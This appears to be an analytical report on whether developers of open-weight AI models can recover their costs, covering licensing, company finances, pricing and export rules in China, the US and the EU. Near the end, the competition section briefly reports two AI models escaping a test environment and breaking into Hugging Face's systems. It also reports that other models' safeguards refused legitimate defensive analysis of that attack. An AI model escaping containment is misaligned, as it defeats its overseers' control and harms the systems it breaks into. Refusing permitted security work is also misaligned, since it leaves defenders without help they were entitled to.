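In this invented example, a developer spends $300 million on a model that customers will use for twelve months, and running it costs $0.50 per million tokens. If the weights are secret, the developer can charge $2.00 per million tokens and keep $1.50. It must then sell 200 trillion tokens to break even ($300 million divided by $1.50 per million tokens).

If the developer publishes the weights, hosts with the same running costs push the price down to $0.60. The developer has to match that price, so it keeps $0.10 and must now sell 3,000 trillion tokens to break even.

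Suppose customers use 25 trillion tokens a month, and the developer still serves 10 trillion of them once other hosts can compete. The table compares four ways of releasing the model.

| Release | Gross profit over twelve months | After the $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Closed throughout | $450 million | +$150 million |
| Open from the first day | $12 million | −$288 million |
| Open from the first day, with hosts paying the developer $0.30 per million tokens | $102 million | −$198 million |
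| Closed for six months, then open | $231 million | −$69 million |

The developer would break even if it delayed releasing the weights by about eight months. But if it trails the frontier, a rival may publish an equally good model within weeks, and the developer would then earn much less than $1.50 per million tokens for the rest of the delay.

A licence fee of $0.96 per million tokens could also cover the whole cost. Customers would pay $1.56, still less than for the closed model. This works only while hosts have no equally good model they can run without a licence fee.

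The example assumes that customers use the same amount at every price, which biases it against open models, because cheaper tokens attract more use. But the developer in the second row sells only 120 trillion tokens and would have to sell 25 times as many to cover the cost.

### What does training cost?

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It said this figure left out earlier research and trial experiments, which a developer also has to pay for, but many people took it for the full cost of the model.

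Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $318 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At that rate it spends about $640 million a year, and its best model still trails the closed frontier by some months. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the cost of taking part well at billions of dollars.

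Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had risen by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, a $300 million model would have a successor costing about $1.7 billion two years later. Meanwhile, Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for using a model of GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. A developer facing both trends has to sell vastly more tokens each year to recover its costs.

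### MongoDB, Elastic and Redis

Companies that wrote open-source software faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when cloud companies began to rent out that software as a service. Three database companies responded by changing their licences.

In October 2018 MongoDB adopted a new licence, which it still uses, that required anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of everything used to run that service. No large cloud company would do that. In January 2019 Amazon launched a rival database, written by its own engineers, that accepted MongoDB's commands. Alibaba's cloud agreed to offer the database with MongoDB's authorisation. MongoDB's revenue grew from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later, about 70% of which came from its own cloud service. The new licence can't explain all of that growth, because MongoDB had launched the cloud service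 in 2016.

Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, dropped its permissive licence in January 2021. Amazon took the last permissive version and developed it into a free competitor called OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added a standard open-source licence as an option. Its founder, Shay Banon, said that the earlier change had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two.

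Redis, whose database holds data in memory for fast access, tightened its licence in March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a free successor, Valkey, with Amazon, Google and Oracle among its backers. Microsoft kept selling Redis under an agreement with the company. In May 2025 Redis brought back an open-source licence. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said the 2024 change had achieved its aim of making Amazon and Google maintain their own version, but had hurt relations with Redis's users.

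None of these changes made Amazon pay for a licence. Each company stopped a competitor from selling its product, but Elastic and Redis each gained a permanent free rival as a result.

An AI developer that tightens its licence has one advantage over a software company that does the same, because its old version is more expensive to improve. Amazon could hire programmers to improve the last free version of Elasticsearch for far less than the cost of writing a new search engine. A host can keep offering Moonshot's Kimi K2 on the old terms, but it would have to pay for a new training run to get something as good as K3. However, a host can replace K3 with a permissively licensed model from DeepSeek much more easily than a company can replace its database. Moonshot's terms for large hosts will probably bring in money only while K3 or its successors are clearly better than the free alternatives.

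### Licences that charge large users

Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. That kept the models from a few of Meta's largest rivals but did not restrict hosts. Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. Moonshot's $20 million threshold applies to hosts, which suits a company whose income comes from its models. Because the licence sets no price, Moonshot can charge more to a host that needs K3 badly.

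Microsoft lets trusted customers license the weights of its MAI models and run them on their own machines, according to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026). Customers get many of the benefits of open weights and Microsoft gets paid, but the public gets no access to the weights. If many large companies only want to run a good model privately, such licences could satisfy them and reduce the demand for published weights.

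### What the accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show

Z.ai and MiniMax publish the weights of their flagship models, and both are listed in Hong Kong, so their results are among the best available evidence on whether open developers can cover their costs. Both earn a growing share of their revenue by running their own models for customers. Z.ai got 84.8% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines in the first half of 2025 and 13.5% a year later, according to the newspaper 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). The business site 虎嗅's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026) gives both companies' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service. Z.ai's annualised revenue comes from 财新's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), and MiniMax's net loss from Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026).

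| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Share from APIs and related business services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan (about $309 million) | $358 million |
| Annualised revenue in August | $1.6 billion | Over $800 million |

Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates the yearly revenue of a company that has just had an unusually good month. Even so, both companies were growing extremely fast.

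Low margins are the main obstacle to recovering costs. Z.ai had 252 million yuan left after paying to run its models, and spent more than eight times that on research. At the same margin, it would need revenue of about $2.4 billion a year to cover research alone, and in August it was earning at two-thirds of that rate. At the 50% margin it had a year earlier, when most of its work was installing models, it would need $1.3 billion a year, which is less than it was earning in August. These estimates leave out sales staff and administration, and assume that research spending stops growing.

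So Z.ai's future depends heavily on whether it can widen its margin while other companies host its models. *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%* (杨, 2026) reports that the gross margin of the company's cloud business went from negative to positive, and 凤凰网 reports that the cost of producing each token fell 80% between January and June. Z.ai also says its prices rose along with its volume.

MiniMax is further from covering its costs. Its adjusted losses, which leave out some accounting items, were running at nearly $590 million a year. At its present margin, the increase from its first-half revenue to its August rate would add only about $100 million a year in gross profit.

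Li Di, who founded the Chinese AI company Nextie, told 北京商报 that both companies had gone back to charging for computing, as cloud companies do. Serving one more user costs an ordinary app almost nothing, but an AI developer pays for chips and electricity with every answer. Another commentator, Wang Chao, said that API income depends almost entirely on how good the model is. If that is right, Z.ai has to keep paying for new models, because otherwise customers would leave, and other companies would already be hosting its old weights.

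### Why would anyone pay the developer?

A customer who can get the same model from a cheaper host needs a reason to buy from its developer. Convenience may be enough for individuals. Interconnects describes releasing the weights behind a paid API as "business suicide" but argues that this is becoming less true as people buy finished tools. Coding subscriptions from Moonshot and Z.ai are in high demand even though the companies' models are free to download. Most programmers would rather pay for a cheap subscription than work out how to run the model themselves.

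Companies that buy tokens in bulk have more reason to shop around. To compete for their business, a developer can run its own model more efficiently than anyone else, or sell something hosts don't have. Thinking Machines, for example, charges for fine-tuning, and Z.ai also charges for services. Large developers such as Google and OpenAI avoid the problem by publishing smaller models and selling access to their best one. Interconnects recommends that open developers move towards small models too, each designed for a few repetitive tasks. It sees demand for models that are ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than the closed ones, which agents like Claude Code could use as tools. Such models are much cheaper to train, so a developer has less to earn back, but this strategy would not help keep an open flagship near the frontier.

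Public money can replace sales altogether. Mozilla points to a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The consortium doesn't have to worry about losing sales to other companies that host its model, but none of the publicly funded projects has trained a model that competes with Kimi K3.

For now, investors are covering most of the losses at Z.ai and MiniMax. In late August they valued Z.ai at 4.6 times as much as MiniMax, although its revenue was only 1.2 times as high. 虎嗅 attributes the gap in valuation to the greater ability of Z.ai's models. That gives an open developer a strong reason to keep improving its flagship model and showing it off, even at a loss. This funding could disappear quickly. MiniMax's shares fell 18% in a day in July, when some early investors became free to sell. Many more shares in both companies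 come onto the market in January 2027.

### DeepSeek raises its prices

DeepSeek charged so little for its models that people spoke of a "death zone" in which more expensive or weaker rivals could not survive. In May 2026 it made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, and in June it announced a surcharge for busy hours. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, gave the new peak price for V4-Pro as $1.77 per million output tokens. In August DeepSeek raised prices much further. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, lists its prices per million output tokens.

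| Model | Before 16 August | Peak hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges peak prices during the Beijing working day, from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. A customer who used V4-Flash evenly around the clock would therefore pay about three times as much as before. An office in New York would pay the lower rate for its whole working day.

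The increase looks smaller when compared with V4-Pro's original price. A 75% discount had brought the price down to $0.87, which implies an original price of about $3.48. The August peak price is only 14% above the original, and the price at other hours is well below it. DeepSeek had mostly withdrawn its own discount, although Mozilla calls this the first rise in the list price of an open model.

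Still, anyone can host V4 under its MIT licence, so a price rise this large should drive customers to other hosts. DeepSeek may have thought those hosts could not take many of its customers. It said it was raising prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests that it had more customers than its chips could serve. Lambert wrote in November that computing was in very short supply. When every host is short of chips, none can easily cut prices to win DeepSeek's customers, and a developer with enough chips can charge more than its running costs. If chips become plentiful, prices should fall back towards those costs, as in the example above. The shortage therefore made the summer of 2026 a good time to be an open developer, and it may partly explain Z.ai's rising prices.

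DeepSeek may also need the money. It was raising funds and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rai notes that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would have to consider investors' expectations for the first time. New shareholders might ask why DeepSeek lets competitors run V4 without paying for it. Even after the increase, V4-Pro at peak hours cost less than a twelfth of the $50 that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5's output. DeepSeek could therefore raise prices further and still stay below those of the closed models, but each increase would give other hosts more reason to undercut it.

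### Closed developers lose money too

Z.ai's losses don't prove that publishing weights keeps it from making a profit. OpenAI faced no competition from other hosts of its flagship model, and it lost money too. The Information reported that in the first half of 2025 OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion, spent $6.7 billion on research and development, and made an operating loss of $7.8 billion. A year later, Z.ai's revenue was about a thirtieth of OpenAI's, and its net loss was about a twenty-fifth of OpenAI's loss.

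Developers of both kinds lose money because they are paying for the next model while they sell the present one. If a closed developer cut its research, it could keep charging for its existing model until a rival matched it, while an open developer would have to compete with hosts on price almost at once. Investors who expect AI spending to slow down eventually therefore have more reason to fund closed developers. They may also worry about cheap open models, since Rai reports that DeepSeek's prices had raised questions about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

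### Can Nvidia afford to keep the frontier open?

Some people argue that rising training costs must eventually put an end to open flagship models. Interconnects predicts that few companies will find an economic reason to build them, and that those that continue will merge or drop out until only the best few remain. It names Nvidia as the one company with an obvious reason to pay for them.

Gee's widely repeated figure of $26 billion for Nvidia's commitment to open models is a real amount, but it probably covers more than open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* traces it to a filing with the American financial regulator and says that Nvidia's executives confirmed the plans to Wired. In November 2025 Nvidia reported $26.0 billion of multi-year agreements to rent computing from cloud companies, according to a copy of its finance chief's commentary published by Boardroom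 Alpha. It said the agreements supported its research and development and its own cloud service, DGX Cloud.

By July 2026 these agreements had grown to $29 billion. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) says the agreements support the development of its open models, including Nemotron, and its software for self-driving vehicles, but it doesn't say how much goes to each. The total is therefore an upper limit on the computing that Nvidia has promised to rent for open models. It leaves out salaries and any work on Nvidia's own machines.

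Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*). According to The Wall Street Journal, Nvidia made a separate $1 billion investment in Poolside, and its aim is an open-weight model that can compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3 (summarised in Tao, 2026, *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*).

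These sums are small for Nvidia, which made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Of the $29 billion, $8 billion falls in its next financial year. That is about eleven days' profit at that rate, and more than twelve times Z.ai's annual research spending. If Z.ai's research spending grew 2.4 times a year, as fast as the cost of the training runs in Cottier's study, it would reach about $3.7 billion in two years. That is more than twice Z.ai's annualised revenue in August, and about five days of Nvidia's profit.

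Z.ai's actual spending has not grown nearly that fast. Its research costs rose by a third in a year while its revenue grew fivefold. Its spending may have grown slowly because a follower can save money by learning from the leaders' methods and outputs, and because Chinese developers may not be able to buy enough chips to spend much more. Rising costs had not yet forced Z.ai to choose between a new flagship and staying in business. Training costs are a better reason to expect fewer companies to publish flagships than to expect none to, because customers need only one good open model, and a single rich sponsor could pay for it.

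Relying on a sponsor is risky because the sponsor can change its mind. Jensen Huang, who had championed open models as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026, and analysts thought losing him would hurt the company, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rivals* (2026). Two days later Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, predicted that Nvidia's generous funding of open models "will very likely dry up". Lambert thinks Nvidia still has a financial interest in open models, because it doesn't want to depend on a few large customers who could design their own chips. But he sees supporting them as one of Huang's personal bets, and expects the new management to concentrate on delivering chips. The Financial Times thought Huang's departure could strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits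 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Nvidia has already signed its cloud contracts, so it will probably have the computing whoever runs the company, but it could use that computing for self-driving software instead of Nemotron. A sponsor that earns no revenue from its models can easily afford an open flagship, but it can also stop funding one without losing any model customers. If Lambert is right, the evidence will appear in Nvidia's 2027 releases before it appears in the company's accounts.

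## How far can governments change what companies release?

A government can stop a company from publishing model weights, or change how much it earns by publishing them. In 2026, Chinese, American and European rules all had some of these effects, although officials mostly wanted to control hacking tools, chips or the spread of technology abroad. Economists have modelled mandates that force developers to publish, but none of the measures below does that.

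### Beijing weighs its options

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing has more influence over the supply than any other government. Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop releases by legal or other means. It allowed companies to release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not think these models were too dangerous.

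Chinese officials were considering limits, though. From June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce discussed foreign access to China's most advanced models behind closed doors with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. Some of the worries were commercial. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that regulators wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's best start-ups and technology. People in the industry warned that tighter controls would slow adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training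 Data and Chip Technology*.

On 17 July, ten days after Reuters reported the talks, China's leader Xi Jinping said in a speech that China must "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point called for security and control, and the phrase about openness comes from a 2017 plan that predates large language models.

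According to Webster, Beijing benefits from openness because open models put Chinese technology into foreign products, may bring customers to Chinese clouds, and undercut expensive American models. Publishing weights also wins start-ups the attention of investors and recruits. These start-ups are short of advanced chips, and a company that publishes its weights can leave foreign hosts to serve foreign customers while it uses its own chips for training. American limits on chip sales to China therefore give Chinese developers more reason to publish their weights, which is presumably an unintended effect.

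Webster doubts the common guess that Beijing will clamp down once open models help dissidents organise. Anyone trying to reach many people in China has to pass identity checks and surveillance, developers build political limits into the weights, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware. Webster thinks hacking is a more likely trigger, but a joint British and American assessment had found recent Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. In October, two months after Webster wrote this, Beijing proposed controls that dealt with hacking directly.

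### The draft of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists among them AI that writes and mutates malicious code, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, AI chip design and the core technology of large language models. The proposal would ban exports of the malicious-code technology and restrict exports of the vulnerability-discovery technology, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

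A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said a model counts as large if it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi site calls its successor, K3.1 Pro, a "3T-class" model.

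How a foreign customer would use the model matters as much as its size.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight model on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| From a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Easier procedures |
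| As a new open-source release | Easier procedures, possibly an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Can be restricted |
| In any form that exports a model trained on "core data" | Prohibited |

How Beijing treats an AI product depends mainly on whether the customer receives the weights. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between using a service and receiving the technology behind it, and Beijing wants to oversee transfers of the technology.

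The exemption for public technology protects everyone who copies weights that have already been published. It does not protect a developer releasing a new model, because the controls apply to the first publication, when the technology is still secret.

The draft therefore reduces what Chinese developers gain from publishing large models but doesn't affect their API income. In the invented example, a trailing developer with a cloud business came out 2 ahead by publishing. If registration, delay and legal risk reduced that gain by more than 2, it would do better to sell access only. The exemption is worth less to a company without enough chips to serve the customers it attracts, so the chip shortage weakens the draft's effect. Open developers outside China would gain if their strongest competitors published less.

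Companies could also adapt in ways that a count of open models would not show. A developer could train a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead of 2.1 trillion. If its model were restricted only by the top-ten rule, it could delay publishing until newer models had pushed that model out of the top ten. The number of open releases would stay the same, but open models would lag further behind the frontier.

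#### What has happened since

Since the day the draft came out, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad. On 22 October the state-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". If the report is true, registration took six days at most. Neither company immediately confirmed the report to Reuters.

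Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download at about the same time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on the American site Hugging Face in early November. K3.1 Pro is well above the proposed limit on parameters, so its release is the best evidence that Beijing was not using the interim rules to block flagship models.

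However, Moonshot did cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Someone who wants those skills back has to supply the missing data, which is harder than removing a model's habit of refusing. Official pressure may affect what open models can do before it affects how many there are.

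The public consultation closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the registration rule still applies and companies planning flagship models for 2027 don't know what conditions they will face. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so.

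### Washington's uneven treatment of open and closed models

The American government has acted most forcefully against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic withdrew both models, then restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

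If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late. The episode made closed American models a riskier purchase for foreign customers, which gave developers competing for those customers more reason to publish weights. It probably gave the leading American developers less reason to do so, because a government willing to withdraw a service after three days would presumably also try to stop them from publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

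Officials also want to test new models before release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days early. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that it and the action against Anthropic together work as a licensing system. Open-weight models fall outside the review, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026).

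The exemption for open models is strange if testing is meant to catch dangerous flaws, because a developer can't repair them once the weights are public. One possible defence is that American open models trail the closed ones, so testers with limited time should look at the closed ones first. The exemption also makes publishing weights slightly more attractive to American developers, since a 30-day wait could use up about a quarter of a closed leader's four-month lead over the open models, and open developers don't have to wait.

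An earlier American rule also exempted open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government later rescinded the rule. China's draft uses the same threshold but would make publishing weights harder and would not affect closed services.

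#### The push to ban Chinese models

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese AI models on cybersecurity grounds. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that a ban on weights anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce, and that critics expected it to encourage monopolies. That same week, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model, and the technology companies' letter defending open weights followed.

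The government could enforce a narrower ban that stopped American hosts, banks and government contractors from using Chinese models, because officials can check which models they use. Chinese developers would gain less from publishing, since they would lose most of their paying American users. American hosts would also lose business. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and other American publishers would gain more from publishing, because their strongest open competitors are Chinese.

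A complete ban on Chinese open models would affect only about 3.6% of American companies' spending on models, though a much larger share of tokens. Open models took 4% of that spending in Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey, and the Chinese site 观察者网 reports that 89% of that 4% went to Chinese models.

By early November no general ban appears to have taken effect. Moonshot could still publish K3.1 Pro on an American site, and Databricks' American and foreign customers were using open models more than ever. But the administration has been able to discourage buyers without a law, because a company choosing a model for the next five years may avoid a Chinese one if a ban is possible. This benefits American open developers too.

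### Where the European exemption stops

The European Union's AI Act normally requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to keep detailed technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers from these requirements if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

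The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption also depends on the licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use, limit user numbers or require some users to get a separate licence. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, so the model would probably not qualify, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

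The European threshold is low for a flagship model. A common estimate of training compute is 6 times the number of parameters active at once times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A successor with four times the compute would lose the exemption, while China's draft threshold would still be more than seven times the successor's compute.

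The EU AI Act gives developers of small and medium models slightly more reason to publish their weights, because doing so saves them paperwork, but it offers no comparable benefit for publishing flagships. It may even discourage developers from publishing flagships, because they can't see how people use downloaded copies and so will struggle to find and report serious incidents, whereas closed developers keep records of requests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. Small companies near the frontier therefore face the largest potential fines relative to their size, and several open developers are that small.

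### Countries that want to run their own models

Many governments care less about what their own companies publish than about whether they can keep using a model made in another country. They saw from the June order how quickly they could lose access. For a hospital network or a tax office outside the United States, open weights are partly insurance against that.

Suppose a ministry gets 100 a year of value from a closed foreign model and would get 85 from an open one on its own machines, after paying for the machines. Losing access to the closed model would do 200 of damage through disruption. The open model is the better choice if the yearly chance of losing access is above 7.5%, because 7.5% of 200 is 15, the difference in value between the two models. Before June 2026, many officials would probably have put the chance below 7.5%. If open models improve until they are worth 95, the threshold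 falls to 2.5%.

Open weights give a country only partial independence. A ministry that runs a Chinese model keeps its copy even if Beijing tightens its controls, but it may not get the next version. Gradient Flow advised readers in July to stop assuming that future Chinese releases would all be open. The government-backed models that Chavez counted elsewhere are far from the frontier, so a country that avoids both powers gives up some capability.

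This demand makes publishing more profitable mainly for companies that sell something along with the weights. Mistral can sell European governments installation and support, and Nvidia can sell them chips. A developer that relies on API fees gains much less, because a ministry that runs the model itself pays no fees. Companies can also sometimes meet the demand without making weights public. Microsoft already licenses its MAI weights privately to trusted customers, and a closed developer could do the same for friendly governments. China's draft would make private licensing harder for Chinese companies, because it can restrict a model on a foreign customer's own servers even if nobody else has the weights.

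### The security case for limits

A government can halt a closed service within days, as Washington did in June, but it cannot recall published weights or restore safeguards removed from a copy. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said its controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure.

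Beijing and Washington are rivals, and both have commercial reasons to leave their AI companies alone, so their shared fear of AI hacking makes it more likely that the danger is real. But both also have other motives. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a researcher calls the AI listings a way to prevent proliferation, while trade professor Cui Fan says the catalogue stops certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". Cui's reason is economic and would apply even to a harmless model.

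Limits on closed models alone lose their effect within months because open models follow close behind. RANE describes GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, so that is probably an overstatement. If that lag held, downloadable models would reach the level of Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. A government that restricted Mythos but let anyone publish an equal model would then delay public access to those capabilities by only about half a year.

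That time is still valuable because defenders with early access to a strong closed model can use it to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else has the same tool. This is a reason to delay releasing the most capable weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold models that match ones already available to download.

A US ban on Chinese models would do little about this danger, because criminals would ignore it and attackers abroad would not be subject to it. It would address a different risk, that a Chinese developer has hidden harmful behaviour in a model American companies rely on. Only the Chinese government can keep a dangerous Chinese model from becoming public, so Beijing's catalogue matters more for hacking than any US restrictions on American buyers.

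### The competition case against them

Three closed developers already took 95% of American companies' spending on models in Menlo's survey. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a market with only a few closed providers concentrates power and makes it easier for them to shape the rules against newcomers. Open models also limit what closed developers can charge, at least for the tasks open models can do. Rules with the same compliance cost for every developer would hurt open developers most, because they earn less per token.

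Closed models cannot serve every use. A rescue drone or a car can't always wait for an answer from a distant data centre or rely on a working connection. Outside companies can also build their own software around an open model, while a closed developer will build only a few such products itself.

Limits can also weaken defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an attack like carrying one out. A compressed version of GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face work out what had happened. This is a single case, and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, though a small company under attack may not have time to apply. By cutting hacking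 data from K3.1 Pro, Moonshot probably made that model less useful to defenders as well.

Two of Brookings' arguments are weaker. The first is that open systems can be the basis for more secure ones because anyone can examine them. That works for ordinary software, where a programmer can find a fault by reading the code. But weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by reading them, although outsiders can test a fixed copy for as long as they like. The second argument compares a ban on Chinese models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which Brookings blames for higher prices and less innovation at home. The tariffs keep out nearly all of the cars, but Americans could still download a banned model, so a ban would probably raise prices less. It would still push cautious companies, which are the most likely to obey, towards closed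 American models.

The two cases conflict most over a model that would be the first of its strength to become public. Publishing it would give attackers something new and also do the most to reduce the leaders' power over prices. Limits on models weaker than the best open ones add little safety and still reduce competition. Officials could limit only models stronger than the best one already available to download, and raise that threshold each time someone publishes a better one. China's top-ten test comes closest to this, but it counts closed models too, so it could apply to a Chinese model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download.

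If only one country set such a limit, the main effect would be to send users to its rival's models. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights above the limit, foreign developers could still use Moonshot's Kimi, and if China stopped Moonshot, they could use models from Amazon or Meta. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use the dialogue to negotiate a common limit, but neither government has yet proposed one for open weights.

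## How can the trend be forecast, and how good were earlier forecasts?

People have been predicting the balance between open and closed models since early 2023, long enough to check some of the predictions. Most forecasters noticed a real pressure but overestimated its effect, with some expecting too much openness and others too little.

### "We Have No Moat"

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors. He wrote that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) later identified Sernau as the author.

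The argument rested on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model by storing a small set of changes instead of a new copy. An update cost about $100, almost anyone could make one, and programmers could stack updates. Sernau expected small models with many such updates to overtake giant ones, which had to go through expensive retraining from scratch.

Open models' share of tokens has grown enormously, but they have not overtaken closed models, which are the best and earn most of the revenue. Open models also did not advance in the way Sernau predicted. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the open models that came closest to the frontier, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as the 540-billion-parameter Google model that Sernau considered a burden.

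The evidence was weak even in 2023. Sernau claimed that the best small open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", partly because testers in one comparison preferred the open model or had no preference more than half the time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), reran old models on four benchmarks from that period. Meta's Llama 2, released three months after the memo, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

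Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Cloutier and colleagues offer a small test of that prediction, since they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 may beat it on their benchmarks. The memo's advice held up better than its predictions, since Google started publishing small models while keeping its best one closed.

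### Two forecasts from 2024

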